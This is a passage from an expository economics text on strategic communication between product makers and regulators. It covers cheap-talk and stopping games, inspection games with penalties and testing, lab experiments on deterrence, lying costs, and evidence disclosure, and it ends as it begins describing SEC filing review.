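So far, the sender has known one fixed fact from the start. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (2020) studies a game in which a new state is drawn every period. The sender sees the current state and recommends stopping or continuing, and the receiver hears only the recommendation. Both do better if she stops in a higher state, but they may disagree about how high the state must be. If the receiver is patient enough, the messages affect her decision in exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the sender recommends stopping when the state passes a threshold, the receiver always obeys, and the sender gets its best possible result.

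A two-day example shows why. Suppose a launch has to happen today or tomorrow, and conditions each day are a random number between 0 and 1. The maker's payoff is the launch day's number, and the regulator's is its square. The maker expects 0.5 tomorrow, so it says "launch" today if conditions are above 0.5. The regulator expects 1/3 tomorrow, so if she could see today's conditions, she would launch only above 0.577. But she hears only "launch", which makes launching today worth 0.583 to her on average. That is more than the 1/3 she expects from waiting, so she agrees. If she hears "wait", launching today is worth 0.083 on average, so she waits. Her average payoff is 0.458, compared with 0.462 if she could see the conditions herself and 0.333 with no report.

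This maker also wants to act a little too early, but the decision-maker follows its advice. In the oil example, the company learns something lasting about the well from a recommendation to drill, and can use it to pick a better date later. Here, today's conditions don't help predict tomorrow's, so she can't use the recommendation that way.

The sender may also learn about a fixed fact gradually. Guo (2016) studied an agent that experiments on the principal's behalf and found a similar asymmetry. The principal has no reason to abandon the best contract later if the agent wants to experiment for longer than she does, but she has a reason if it wants to stop sooner. The receiver does worse in *Persuading while Learning* (2024), where a sender that wants her to adopt a product can commit to a policy for its recommendations. Under the sender's best policy, she is only just willing to adopt whenever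 it recommends adoption, so she gains nothing by following its advice. Making her more willing would give her extra information without benefiting the sender.

### Waiting for a sign of trouble

In *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, Budkuley and Choudhari (2026) consider a receiver who watches for a sudden change, such as the failure of an asset. In their example, a hedge fund wants time to sell the asset before a rating agency notices that it has failed. The agency suffers one loss if it downgrades too early and another that grows with each period of delay. It can also pay for audits, or "probes". The fund commits in advance to how its signals will look before and after the failure, for each probe the agency might choose.

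The agency's best response is to act once the probability that the failure has happened reaches a threshold, which depends on its current beliefs. Until then, it picks the probe that best balances cost against information. Budkuley and Choudhari conclude that the fund can do as well as if it could choose any spread of final beliefs for the agency that averages to the agency's initial belief. It is safer to read this result as an upper limit on how well the fund can do, because signals that depend only on whether the failure has happened yet cannot produce every such spread.

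Their numerical example doesn't really show a gain from deception. The sender gets 1 only if the change happens on date 1 and the receiver acts on that date. The receiver thinks the change has a 20 per cent chance of happening then and will act on that date only if the chance is at least 30 per cent, so without a signal the sender gets nothing. A signal that sometimes raises her estimate to exactly 30 per cent gives the sender 0.2 on average, the same as telling her the truth.

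They also argue that the freedom to choose probes limits the sender's power to mislead. But in their model the sender designs what each probe shows. Unless something restricts that design, the sender could make every probe return the same signals. An agency that audits only the figures the fund prepared for it may therefore learn very little from a second audit.

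## Waiting for a test: checks, penalties and lies

A regulator who runs her own test doesn't have to rely on the maker's figures. The test may expose a lie before she decides, and the maker has to weigh that risk when it reports. But tests take time and money, and she won't pay for one unless she suspects that some claims are false. This limits how honest the reports can become.

### A constructed example

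This example uses made-up numbers. One product in five is dangerous, and only the maker knows whether its own product is. The maker either claims that the product is safe or admits that it is dangerous, and an admission leads to rejection. The payoffs are:

- The regulator gains 2 by approving a safe product, loses 10 by approving a dangerous one, and gets 0 if she rejects.
- The maker of a dangerous product gets 1 if she approves it, 0 if it admits the danger, and −1 if a test catches it in a lie.
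- Waiting for a test costs the regulator 0.4. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous products and never fails a safe one.

Suppose first that she can't wait. If she believed claims of safety, every maker of a dangerous product would claim it was safe, because approval is worth 1 to the maker and admitting the danger is worth 0. One claim in five would then be false, and approving the products would give her 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average. So she doesn't believe any claim of safety, rejects every product and gets 0.

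The option to wait changes this, but it can't produce full honesty. If every maker of a dangerous product admitted the danger, every claim of safety would be true, and she would have no reason to spend 0.4 on checking. She would approve those products at once, so a maker could lie without risk. The makers of dangerous products can't all lie either, because she would then test every product, and a liar could expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than admitting the danger.

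In equilibrium, therefore, some makers lie and she tests some of the claims. Each side must be indifferent between its two options, which gives:

- false share of safety claims = cost of waiting / (catch rate × loss from a dangerous approval) = 0.4 / (0.8 × 10) = 5%
- share of claims tested = maker's gain from approval / (catch rate × (gain + penalty)) = 1 / (0.8 × 2) = 62.5%

She would test all the claims if more than 5 per cent were false, and none if fewer were. Exactly 5 per cent are false when 4/19 of the makers of dangerous products, or about 21 per cent, lie and the rest admit the danger.

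Her expected payoff is about 1.18. She could get 0.8 by ignoring the reports and testing every product, so about two thirds of her payoff comes from the test itself. The remaining 0.38 comes from the admissions that the prospect of a test prompts.

### The value of a promise to check

If the regulator could commit to waiting after 62.5 per cent of safety claims, or slightly more to break the tie, no maker would gain by lying. All dangerous products would drop out, and her expected payoff would be 0.8 × (2 − 0.625 × 0.4) = 1.4.

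The promise is worth about 0.22 to her, but it's hard to keep because she would be paying for tests that never found anything, and each time she would do better to skip the test. After ten years of clean results, a budget office might well conclude that the tests were a waste of money. If it cut them, applicants would start lying again. A rule that sent a random 62.5 per cent of applications to a laboratory would solve the problem if she couldn't waive it. In the repair game, by contrast, she needed to promise not to ask.

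### Heavier penalties and cheaper tests

The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes. The last column assumes she can commit to a rate of waiting.

| Change | Makers of dangerous products who lie | Claims tested | Her payoff | Her payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 62.5% | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Maker gets −3 if caught | 21% | 31% | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Waiting costs 0.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 1.39 | 1.50 |
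| Test catches every dangerous product | 17% | 50% | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| Maker gets 0 if caught | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lowering the maker's payoff when caught from −1 to −3, for instance through a larger fine, halves the amount of testing but doesn't change the amount of lying. Each test deters more, so she needs fewer to keep makers indifferent. The amount of lying depends on what makes a test worthwhile for her, which the fine doesn't affect. Her own payoff also stays the same unless she can commit.

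A smaller loss from waiting does reduce lying. If the loss is 0.2, she is willing to test when only one claim in forty is false, so the share of makers who lie falls to about 10 per cent. Her payoff rises to 1.39, almost as much as she would have gained by committing at the original loss. If the loss is more than 4/3, she never tests and again rejects everything.

Some penalty is still necessary. If a maker that was caught lying got 0, the same as for an admission, it would have nothing to lose by lying. Every maker would then claim to be safe, and only the test could show which ones were not. Once the payoff from being caught falls below −0.25, lying drops from 100 per cent to 21 per cent. Raising the penalty further reduces only the testing.

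### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

The example is what game theorists call an inspection game. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) ran an experiment with 196 people to test the surprising prediction that heavier penalties reduce checking and leave offending unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009) give a fuller account of the same experiment in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

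The subjects, students in Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of them, could pay 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen, and earned 10 points for detecting a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. Half the sessions began with the low fine.

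In equilibrium, the theft rate equals the inspector's cost divided by the reward, which is 5/10, or 50 per cent, regardless of the fine. The inspection rate equals the thief's gain divided by the fine, so raising the fine from 6 to 25 should lower the inspection rate from 83 per cent (5/6) to 20 per cent (5/25). The table compares these predictions with the range that covers the middle half of the rounds.

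| | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fine, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low fine, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High fine, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| High fine, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut, 2006), presented at a conference, gives preliminary estimates that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The theory predicts no change in theft and a 63-point fall in inspections.

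The thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors they faced. A theft gains 1.7 points on average with a fine of 6 and an inspection rate of 55 per cent, but loses 5 points with a fine of 25 and an inspection rate of 40 per cent. The inspectors failed to adjust, but they had little reason to, since inspecting gained them about 1 point on average when 60 per cent of the thieves stole and lost them about 1 point when 40 per cent did. Inspectors also earned only 2 cents per point, compared with 10 cents for thieves, which may be part of the explanation.

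Rauhut and Junker attribute the result to limited rationality. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from their own experience. When the players responded exactly to these estimates, the average rates matched the equilibrium. When about half of each decision was random, the rates came close to those of the real subjects. Rauhut also found that people learn slowly in this game.

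The results suggest that a penalty can reduce lying if the regulator checks partly out of habit. An agency that keeps testing at its old rate after the fine rises has, in effect, committed to that rate, which is impossible in the theory. The experiment doesn't show how long the habit would last, because 15 rounds is a short time for an agency. It also involved no reports, so it tests only how checking and penalties interact.

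Rauhut (2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) later varied the inspectors' incentives instead, in an experiment with 200 subjects. The theory predicts that stronger incentives reduce crime and leave inspections unchanged, just as a cheaper test reduces lying in the constructed example. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections rose.

Deterrence also depends on what potential offenders know. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three, in which one person could take money intended for the German Red Cross. That person knew the sanction but not the chance of detection, which another member, the enforcer, had chosen and usually paid for. When someone had chosen the sanction deliberately, enforcers picked a higher chance of detection alongside a higher sanction, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. But potential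 offenders' estimates of the chance of detection were, on average, about the same at every sanction. A regulator who commits to testing 62.5 per cent of claims would therefore be wise to publish the figure.

### When her own evidence makes the report worse

In the constructed example, the maker's claims were worthless before the regulator had a test, so the test could only improve them. If the maker's claims are already useful, the regulator's own evidence can make the maker's report worse.

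In the two-way report at b = 1/10, type 0.25 wants 0.35 but truthfully says "below 0.3" and accepts 0.15, because "above 0.3" would lead to 0.65. Now suppose that the decision-maker's own test shows whether the state is above or below 0.5, and that the maker knows this. If type 0.25 says "above 0.3", she combines the claim with her test result, concludes that the state is between 0.3 and 0.5, and chooses 0.4. That is very close to the 0.35 that type 0.25 wants. Because exaggerating no longer risks moving her choice too far, type 0.25 lies, as does every type between 0.175 and 0.3.

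In *Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014), the decision-maker has this kind of knowledge, but the expert doesn't know where her dividing line is. She responds less to advice, and the expert's advice becomes more biased. For some dividing lines, she is worse off than if she had known nothing, though Moreno de Barreda notes that she still gains on average.

Moreno de Barreda's own model allows a worse result. In her example, the state is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the maker's bias is 1/3. If the regulator has no evidence, the maker can credibly say whether the state is 0 or one of the higher two. The regulator then chooses 0 if told the state is 0, and 3/4 otherwise. When the state is 0, the maker wants 1/3, which is closer to 0 than to 3/4, so it reports honestly.

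She now gets a test with three possible results:

| Test result | State 0 | State 1/2 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% | 70% |

Suppose the type 0 maker lies and says the state is 1/2 or 1. With probability 0.7, the test gives 0. She believes the maker, so she rules out state 0, and the test result rules out state 1. She then chooses 1/2, which is only 1/6 away from what the maker wants. With probability 0.3, the test gives 1/2 and she chooses 0.65. The maker's expected loss is about 0.05 from lying and 0.11 from telling the truth. The maker therefore lies, so no report can be informative.

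Her expected losses are:

| What she relies on | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 |
| Her test alone | 0.071 |
| The maker's report alone | 0.042 |
| Both, if the maker still reported as before | 0.028 |

The decision-maker might hope for 0.028 when she buys the test, but she ends up with 0.071. She would do better to promise not to run it, but that promise would be hard to keep, because once she has heard a report, more evidence always helps her.

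The test also has an effect that favours honesty. The maker can no longer predict her decision exactly, and since it dislikes risk, it has some reason to send a more precise message to reduce that uncertainty. Moreno de Barreda proves that this effect is the weaker of the two when the evidence is unbiased and its errors are symmetric. A sufficiently biased expert stops communicating however precise the evidence is, and sufficiently precise evidence ends communication whatever the expert's bias. Very precise evidence does little harm, since she then hardly needs the expert. The harm is greatest when her evidence is precise enough to stop the maker from communicating but too imprecise to replace what it would have told her.

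The result depends on the kind of error in the signal. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, study a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and the receiver can't tell which. If the report contradicts the signal, she assumes the signal is noise and ignores it, so it no longer softens the effect of a lie. If the two agree, she trusts the signal more and moves her decision towards the true state. Suppose that b = 1/10, the signal is right half the time, and the true state is just below 0.3. When the signal is right, an honest "below" leads her to choose about 0.265 instead of 0.15, while a false "above" still leads her to choose 0.65. The maker wants 0.4, so honesty becomes more attractive. Ishida and Shimizu show that every equilibrium of the model without a signal survives when she has this kind of signal, and that more informative equilibria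 become possible. At b = 0.25, where a single report is normally worthless, the maker can convey some information.

They reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2016 paper with only two states, in which the expert's information is also imperfect. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, summarise the paper as showing that no informative equilibrium exists if the receiver's information is accurate enough, even when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Moreno de Barreda explains why for the case where both are equally well informed. The expert's message affects the decision only when it contradicts what the receiver already believes. Both sides are then unsure of the truth, and in that model uncertainty makes their preferences differ.

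Even a little private information on the receiver's side can eliminate the sender's best equilibrium. Arieli and colleagues show this for senders who want the same decision in both of two possible states. The equilibrium survives only if it reveals nothing or if some message reveals one of the states for certain. Otherwise, the sender has to be indifferent between its messages in both states. That is easy when the receiver has no private information, but her private signal is more likely to be favourable in one state than in the other, so the indifference breaks down.

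None of these models includes a penalty for a sender whose report is contradicted by the evidence. The evidence only changes the decision that follows a lie, and often moves it closer to what the sender wanted. In the constructed example, the test drew out admissions because being caught was worse for the sender than admitting the danger. When catching a liar has no consequences beyond the decision itself, a regulator should expect her tests to be less useful for getting honest reports, and in some cases they will make the reports worse.

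### Lies that cost something in themselves

Even when nobody imposes a fine, people can have reasons not to lie. Staff may have to spend weeks falsifying data, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a disincentive to the Crawford-Sobel model and finds that almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they are. The receiver can infer low states from the inflated claims, but senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate and pool on the highest claims.

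Suppose b = 1/10 and exaggerating by a given amount hurts the maker as much as a decision that misses its preferred one by the same amount. A maker in state 0.5 then claims almost exactly 0.6, and the regulator subtracts 0.1 and chooses 0.5. If it had claimed 0.5, she would have taken the state to be about 0.4. Makers in states above about 0.86 all claim 1. The regulator's expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0308 when lying carries no penalty. The maker's loss also falls, from 0.0408 to about 0.02, even including the harm from exaggerating. These reports are far more informative than the two-way report, though less honest by the literal standard because nearly all of them are false.

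As the deterrent to lying grows stronger, claims approach the truth, and as it weakens, more makers pool on extremely inflated claims. The paper mentions random audits as one deterrent. But if the regulator decides whether to audit, the commitment problem returns. When she can already work out the state from an inflated claim, an audit would teach her nothing, so she wouldn't pay for one. The deterrents that last are those that don't depend on her decision, such as the work of falsifying data.

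### Losing her trust

A maker that expects to deal with the same regulator for years also risks its credibility by lying. Suppose a new product comes up each year and the truth about each one emerges after the decision. The regulator could threaten never to believe the maker again if she catches it lying. After one lie they would babble forever, and a patient maker would always tell the truth to avoid that. The regulator could then choose her favourite decision every time.

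Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that anyone would carry out this threat. Once the maker has lied, babbling hurts the regulator too, so both sides would rather forgive and start again. The threat doesn't deter a maker that expects to be forgiven. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the regulator to a parent who warns a child that nobody believes a liar but doesn't want to stop listening.

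They therefore consider only agreements in which the two sides would never both prefer to switch to another phase of the same agreement. A punishment meets this test only if the regulator does at least as well by carrying it out as by forgiving the maker. If she already gets her favourite decision with full information, any punishment would leave her worse off, so none can meet the test. They prove that her payoff must stay some distance below this ideal, however patient both sides are.

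The regulator can get a compromise, though, in which the maker tells the truth and she gives it part of what it wants. If the maker lies, she can withdraw the concession for a while, which she doesn't mind doing. In the Crawford-Sobel model, the compromise is always closer to her favourite decision than to the maker's. At b = 1/10 and a state of 0.5, she would choose something between 0.5 and 0.55, so her loss would be below 0.0025, compared with 0.0308 from a single report. She does worse as the maker's bias grows, but always better than with babbling. In this model, the concession keeps the reports truthful, although someone who saw only her decisions might think the maker had captured her, since she knows the exact state and still chooses something looser than she would like.

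These results assume that the truth comes out after every decision. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that a receiver who never learns the truth can still discipline a sender by counting its messages. Suppose that the maker submits hundreds of products, a fifth of which are dangerous, and values each approval equally. The regulator accepts claims of safety for 80 per cent of them and treats any further claims as admissions of danger. Since the maker gains nothing by using a claim for a dangerous product instead of a safe one, it may as well be truthful. The regulator's payoff depends heavily on the quota, however. With the payoffs of the constructed example, a truthful maker and a quota of 80 per cent would give the regulator 1.6 per product on average. If she accepted claims for 96 per cent of the products, one approval in six would be dangerous, and she would be no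 better off than if she rejected them all.

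## Reporters who are still learning, or who hold back evidence

In most of the models so far, the maker knows the state before anyone asks. Real companies often find out how safe a product is by testing it, sometimes because a regulator asked for the tests. A regulator who can influence what the maker learns, and when, is more likely to get an honest report than one who can only repeat her questions.

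### Tests in a fixed order

In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the decision-maker chooses a series of tests, which the reporter carries out in private. The decision-maker never sees the results, so the reports are still cheap talk. Each test shows the reporter only whether the state is above a cut-off, and the cut-offs fall from one test to the next. When the reporter says that the state is above a cut-off, the testing ends and the decision-maker decides.

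With seven tests and a bias of 1/10, Ivanov's formula gives cut-offs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If the maker says "above" at the first test, she chooses 0.95. If it first says "above" at the second test, she chooses 0.85, and so on. If it says "below" every time, she chooses 0.1.

Suppose the maker has just learned that the state is between 0.6 and 0.7. On average it would like a decision of 0.75, but it could have gotten that only by saying "above" at the previous test, before it knew the state so precisely. The highest decision it can still get is 0.65, by telling the truth.

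One test earlier, the maker knew only that the state was between 0 and 0.7, so the decision it wanted was 0.45 on average. Lying would have ended the testing and fixed the decision at 0.75 before the maker learned any more. Its expected loss would have been about 0.131, compared with 0.012 if it reported honestly throughout. A maker that had known from the beginning that the state was 0.65 would have told the lie.

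The table shows how close the regulator comes to full information at this level of bias.

| What she relies on | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.0833 |
| Best single report from a maker that knows the state | 0.0308 |
| Best binding rule for a maker that knows the state | 0.0087 |
| One test that sorts products into five equal grades | 0.0033 |
| Seven tests with falling cut-offs | 0.0018 |
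| Unlimited tests with falling cut-offs | 0.0013 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the maker partly ignorant. If it learns only which fifth of the scale its product belongs to, the decision it wants is on average halfway between the one for its own grade and the one for the next, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Further tests add detail about the safer products, where ordinary cheap talk is vaguest. With unlimited tests, the decision-maker would learn every state above 0.4 almost exactly, but for states below 0.4 she would learn only which half of that range the state was in. The method works only if the bias is below 1/4.

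She doesn't have to promise to keep to the schedule. Ivanov proves that the maker can enforce the schedule by babbling, or giving uninformative answers, if she departs from it. She also won't be tempted to keep asking once the tests are over, because the remaining range is too narrow for another informative answer.

Ivanov assumes that the regulator loses nothing by testing or waiting. Seven tests reduce her loss by only about 0.0015 more than the single five-grade test does, so a regulator who minded the extra waiting even slightly would prefer the single test. In Ivanov's own example, with a bias of 3/14, two tests with cut-offs at 6/7 and 3/7 bring her loss to about 1/75, close to the limit of about 1/76.

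A more serious problem is that what the maker already knows may give it a reason to lie. A maker that already knew the state was above 0.6, and then learned that it was below 0.7, could claim "above 0.7" and get exactly the 0.75 it wanted. Ivanov says that private knowledge of whether the state is above or below some level would not affect the maker's honesty, which seems too strong.

### When the expert chooses what to examine

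Gradual learning can help even if the decision-maker has no control over it. *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission* (Frug, 2013) studies an expert who privately chooses what to examine and decides when to submit a single report. In one version of the paper's example of a patient with a headache, the patient has one of nine disorders, ranked by severity, or nothing wrong, and all ten possibilities are equally likely. Each examination takes a day and shows whether the patient has one particular disorder. The decision-maker wants the treatment to match the disorder, and the expert wants it one grade stronger. Both strongly want to avoid treating a healthy patient or leaving a sick one untreated.

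In equilibrium, the expert checks the most severe disorder first, works downwards and reports as soon as he finds the cause. The decision-maker always learns the truth. She prescribes treatment 9 if he reports on the first day, treatment 8 if he reports on the second, and so on.

The expert could cheat by swapping the examinations for disorders 6 and 5, so that he checks for disorder 5 on the fourth day. If the patient has disorder 5, the patient gets treatment 6, as the expert wanted, and the expert's loss falls from 1 to 0. But if the patient has disorder 6, the expert finds out a day late and the patient gets treatment 5 when the expert wanted 7, so the expert's loss rises from 1 to 4. Because the two disorders are equally likely, the swap raises his expected loss. If something is always wrong with the patient, full honesty is no longer possible, but Frug shows that the decision-maker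 can still identify every disorder except 2 and 3.

The result depends on which tests the expert can run. Frug also considers an expert who can privately test whether the state is above any cut-off he likes. No equilibrium is then more informative than the best single report in the Crawford-Sobel model, however long he takes. When he tests the boundary between two intervals, he can still obtain either decision, so he chooses a boundary at which he is indifferent between the two decisions, as a fully informed expert would. A regulator who hopes to benefit from Ivanov's scheme therefore has to control both which tests the maker runs and their order.

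### A decision in every period

A regulator who acts repeatedly has another way to reward honesty. *Dynamic strategic information transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2014) studies an expert who knows the state from the start and sends a message in every period, and a decision-maker who acts on each message. It shows that the decision-maker can learn the exact state after a finite number of periods.

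In Golosov and colleagues' construction, very different types begin by sending the same message. Suppose types 0.2 and 0.9 do this at a bias of 1/10. The regulator can then safely ask which of the two she is facing, because type 0.2 wants a decision of 0.3 and would hate one of 0.9. But type 0.2 could instead send the message meant for a different pair, such as 0.3 and 1, and then claim to be 0.3. The regulator's early actions have to make this unattractive. She may not like taking these actions, but she does so because the expert would otherwise stop providing information.

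A regulator who sets temporary restrictions and revises them each year can use early actions in this way, but one who only postpones a single decision cannot. Interim decisions may therefore bring out more of the truth than asking questions for the same number of years. However, if reports are restricted to dividing the scale into ever finer intervals, full revelation is impossible even with repeated actions.

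### When silence is bad news

Now suppose the maker has hard evidence, a test result that proves the state and that it can withhold but not forge. It wants the loosest treatment, whatever the state. If the regulator knows the maker has a result, the maker gains nothing by withholding it. If every maker stayed silent, she would choose 0.5, so those above 0.5 would show their results. She would then choose 0.25 for the silent ones, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the maker of the most dangerous product is still silent, so the regulator learns the truth immediately and has no need to wait.

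Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is harder to interpret if the maker may have nothing to show. Suppose half the makers have a result and she can't tell which half. Her decision after silence is the average state among the silent makers, some of whom have no evidence while others are hiding it. A maker with a result shows it only if it is better than this average, which is about 0.414 when every state is equally likely.

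Waiting can help here because the excuse of having no evidence becomes less plausible as more makers get results. If 90 per cent of makers have a result by the time she decides, the cut-off falls to 0.24, and at 99 per cent to 0.09. She therefore gets more of the truth, though later.

Reporters may also choose when to disclose. In *Not Only What but Also When* (2014), Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz study a manager who may learn several pieces of news over time and cares about the share price throughout. In equilibrium, investors interpret the same news more favourably if it comes out later, even though the date the manager learns it is unrelated to the firm's value. A later report may therefore earn more trust, which gives reporters some reason to delay.

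### Silence and lies in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment comparing messages that can be false with messages that can only conceal. In the basic treatment, described in an earlier version of the paper, 70 subjects played 25 rounds. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose how often to say "red" and "blue" for each colour of ball, and the receiver could see these probabilities.

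In theory, the sender should always say "red" when the ball is red and say it half the time when the ball is blue. A receiver who hears "red" then thinks both colours equally likely and is just willing to guess red. The correlation between the ball and the guess would be 0.50. If receivers had reasoned correctly, the senders' choices in the last ten rounds would have produced an average correlation of 0.41. Strategies varied a lot. Roughly a quarter were largely truthful, another quarter conveyed almost nothing, and about 35 per cent were close to the predicted mixture.

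In other treatments, the sender could sometimes secretly revise the message after seeing the ball, and in some of these a rule prevented lying but allowed silence. The theory predicts that commitment will make senders more informative if they can lie and less informative if they can only stay silent. Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. With full commitment, the rule against lying should in theory make no difference, but senders conveyed more information when it applied. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders behave as if they had no commitment, which leads them to reveal too much when they can't lie and too little when they can.

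When commitment was weak and lying impossible, senders revealed less than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues point to earlier experiments with similar results, in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The experiment has no repeated questions, but it suggests that evidence that can't be forged is valuable even when receivers infer too little from its absence.

### Whether the maker finds out at all

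The makers in the disclosure example got their evidence by chance. If they have to pay for a test, strict questioning may discourage them from running it.

Suppose half the makers can test their product, and the regulator can't tell which half. If makers may hide bad results, a maker that tests can expect an average decision of about 0.586, because it shows a good result and hides a bad one. A maker that doesn't test gets 0.414. A maker that can test will do so as long as testing costs less than the difference, about 0.17.

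Now suppose the regulator can force makers to hand over every result they have. Silence then means only that the maker hasn't tested, so she chooses 0.5. A maker that tests also expects her to choose 0.5 on average, but it has to pay for the test. No maker will therefore test, and her expected loss rises from 0.057 to 0.083. If she could also force every maker that is able to test to do so, her loss would be 0.042. Requiring makers to answer questions about known dangers can therefore backfire unless they are also required to look for them.

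Something similar can happen with cheap talk. In a review of related work, Frug describes a 2013 model by Di Pei in which the sender pays to learn and the receiver can't see how much it has learned. The sender passes on everything it learns, but its report is always less informative than the best report from a sender that already knew the state. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani found that a receiver who can see how many trials the sender runs can induce it to run more than it otherwise would. So the regulator may gain more from checking how hard the maker has looked than from asking again what it found.

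### Extra tests that nobody hears about

A maker that openly carries out an agreed test can still run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that first commits to a public experiment, and can then run extra experiments and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many extra experiments the sender can run.

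In their example, a receiver takes action 0 if she thinks the chance that the state is good is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender always wants the highest action. Suppose the public experiment leaves her belief at 1/2, so she would choose action 2. The sender can then secretly run a test that reveals the state. If the state is good, the sender shows her the result and she takes action 3. If it is bad, the sender hides the result and she still takes action 2, provided she doesn't suspect a secret test.

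The receiver does suspect hidden tests, so she counts silence after the public experiment against the sender. Dai and colleagues prove that this suspicion can leave the sender worse off than if it could promise to run no more tests. The problem disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many extra tests are possible. For example, if the limit is three, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by running three uninformative tests and disclosing them all.

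The suspicion is reasonable in practice. Dai and colleagues cite research that found that, of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9 per cent met the one-year deadline. A regulator could ask a maker how many tests it ran, but she can't verify the answer unless she has a register of tests or some other way to limit or count them.

### Evidence that arrives bit by bit

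Sometimes the receiver sees every result as it comes in, and the sender controls only when the testing stops. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) study a sender who can also blur the evidence. They assume that the sender commits to a policy in advance and that delay hurts the sender, with each extra day hurting at least as much as the last. They find that the sender does best by showing everything and persuading only through its choice of when to stop.

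This holds only if the public never learns faster than it would by watching all the evidence arrive. Urgun and Whitmeyer give an example in which the sender stays silent while evidence accumulates, reduces it to a one-word verdict, and then releases that verdict quickly. The sender does better than it could if the public watched the evidence arrive, because the verdict combines strong evidence with moderately good evidence.

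A regulator may still gain little from seeing every test result. In the constructed example, she approves a product only if the chance that it is dangerous is at most one in six. If testing costs the maker almost nothing, the maker stops as soon as the results bring her estimate down to one in six, and otherwise continues until they show that the product is almost certainly dangerous. She then does no better than if she had rejected every product.

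Urgun and Whitmeyer show that when the receiver can also stop, and a somewhat stronger condition holds, an open policy can replace one that blurs the evidence and leave both sides at least as well off. The receiver gains only a shorter wait, since her final decisions are no better than before.

A sender that benefits when the receiver waits can keep her waiting by promising to reveal the truth later. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study a biased sender that controls disclosure while the receiver chooses when to act. According to Urgun and Whitmeyer's summary, the sender's best policy is to disclose everything after a delay, because this persuades the receiver not to act yet. In Ali's *Disclosure in Multistage Projects* (2019), a receiver pays to keep a project going, and only the sender can see whether its first stage has succeeded. If the sender promises to announce success at once,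 the receiver grows more discouraged each day without news and soon gives up. Promising news at a later date can keep her on the project longer.

These senders can commit to what they will disclose. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021), neither side can commit to anything, and both bear a cost for as long as the sender produces evidence. The example is a salesperson and a buyer who may leave at any moment. If the buyer expects to learn too little, he decides at once. The salesperson then has only a moment to persuade him and tries for a quick sale, so the buyer does learn too little. In other equilibria, the buyer expects to learn enough to make listening worthwhile. If the salesperson stops providing information, the buyer waits for more instead of buying, so the salesperson has to continue.

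As the cost of producing and hearing evidence approaches zero, the possible outcomes range from one in which the buyer gains nothing to one in which he learns almost the whole truth. Patience alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

In a footnote, Che and colleagues compare their model with Henry and Ottaviani's 2019 model of regulatory approval, where the applicant can't stop testing without abandoning its application. An approver who can't commit to anything can still refuse to decide, which forces the applicant to keep testing, and the only equilibrium is the best one for her. If the applicant could pause without withdrawing, the whole range of outcomes would be possible again. A regulator's power to wait is therefore worth much more if applications lapse when testing stops.

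## Evidence from regulators that ask again before they decide

Two American agencies routinely question companies in rounds, and both can hold up something the company wants while they wait for answers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) questions companies about the documents they file for investors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) questions companies that want to sell a new drug.

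Neither agency relies on cheap talk. US law makes companies liable for false statements in their securities filings and for leaving out facts that would matter to an investor. A drug application consists largely of trial results, much closer to hard evidence than to talk. A company that improves its answer after a second question may therefore be thinking about a lawsuit as well as the regulator's decision.

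### How a securities filing gets through review

According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), a review works as follows:

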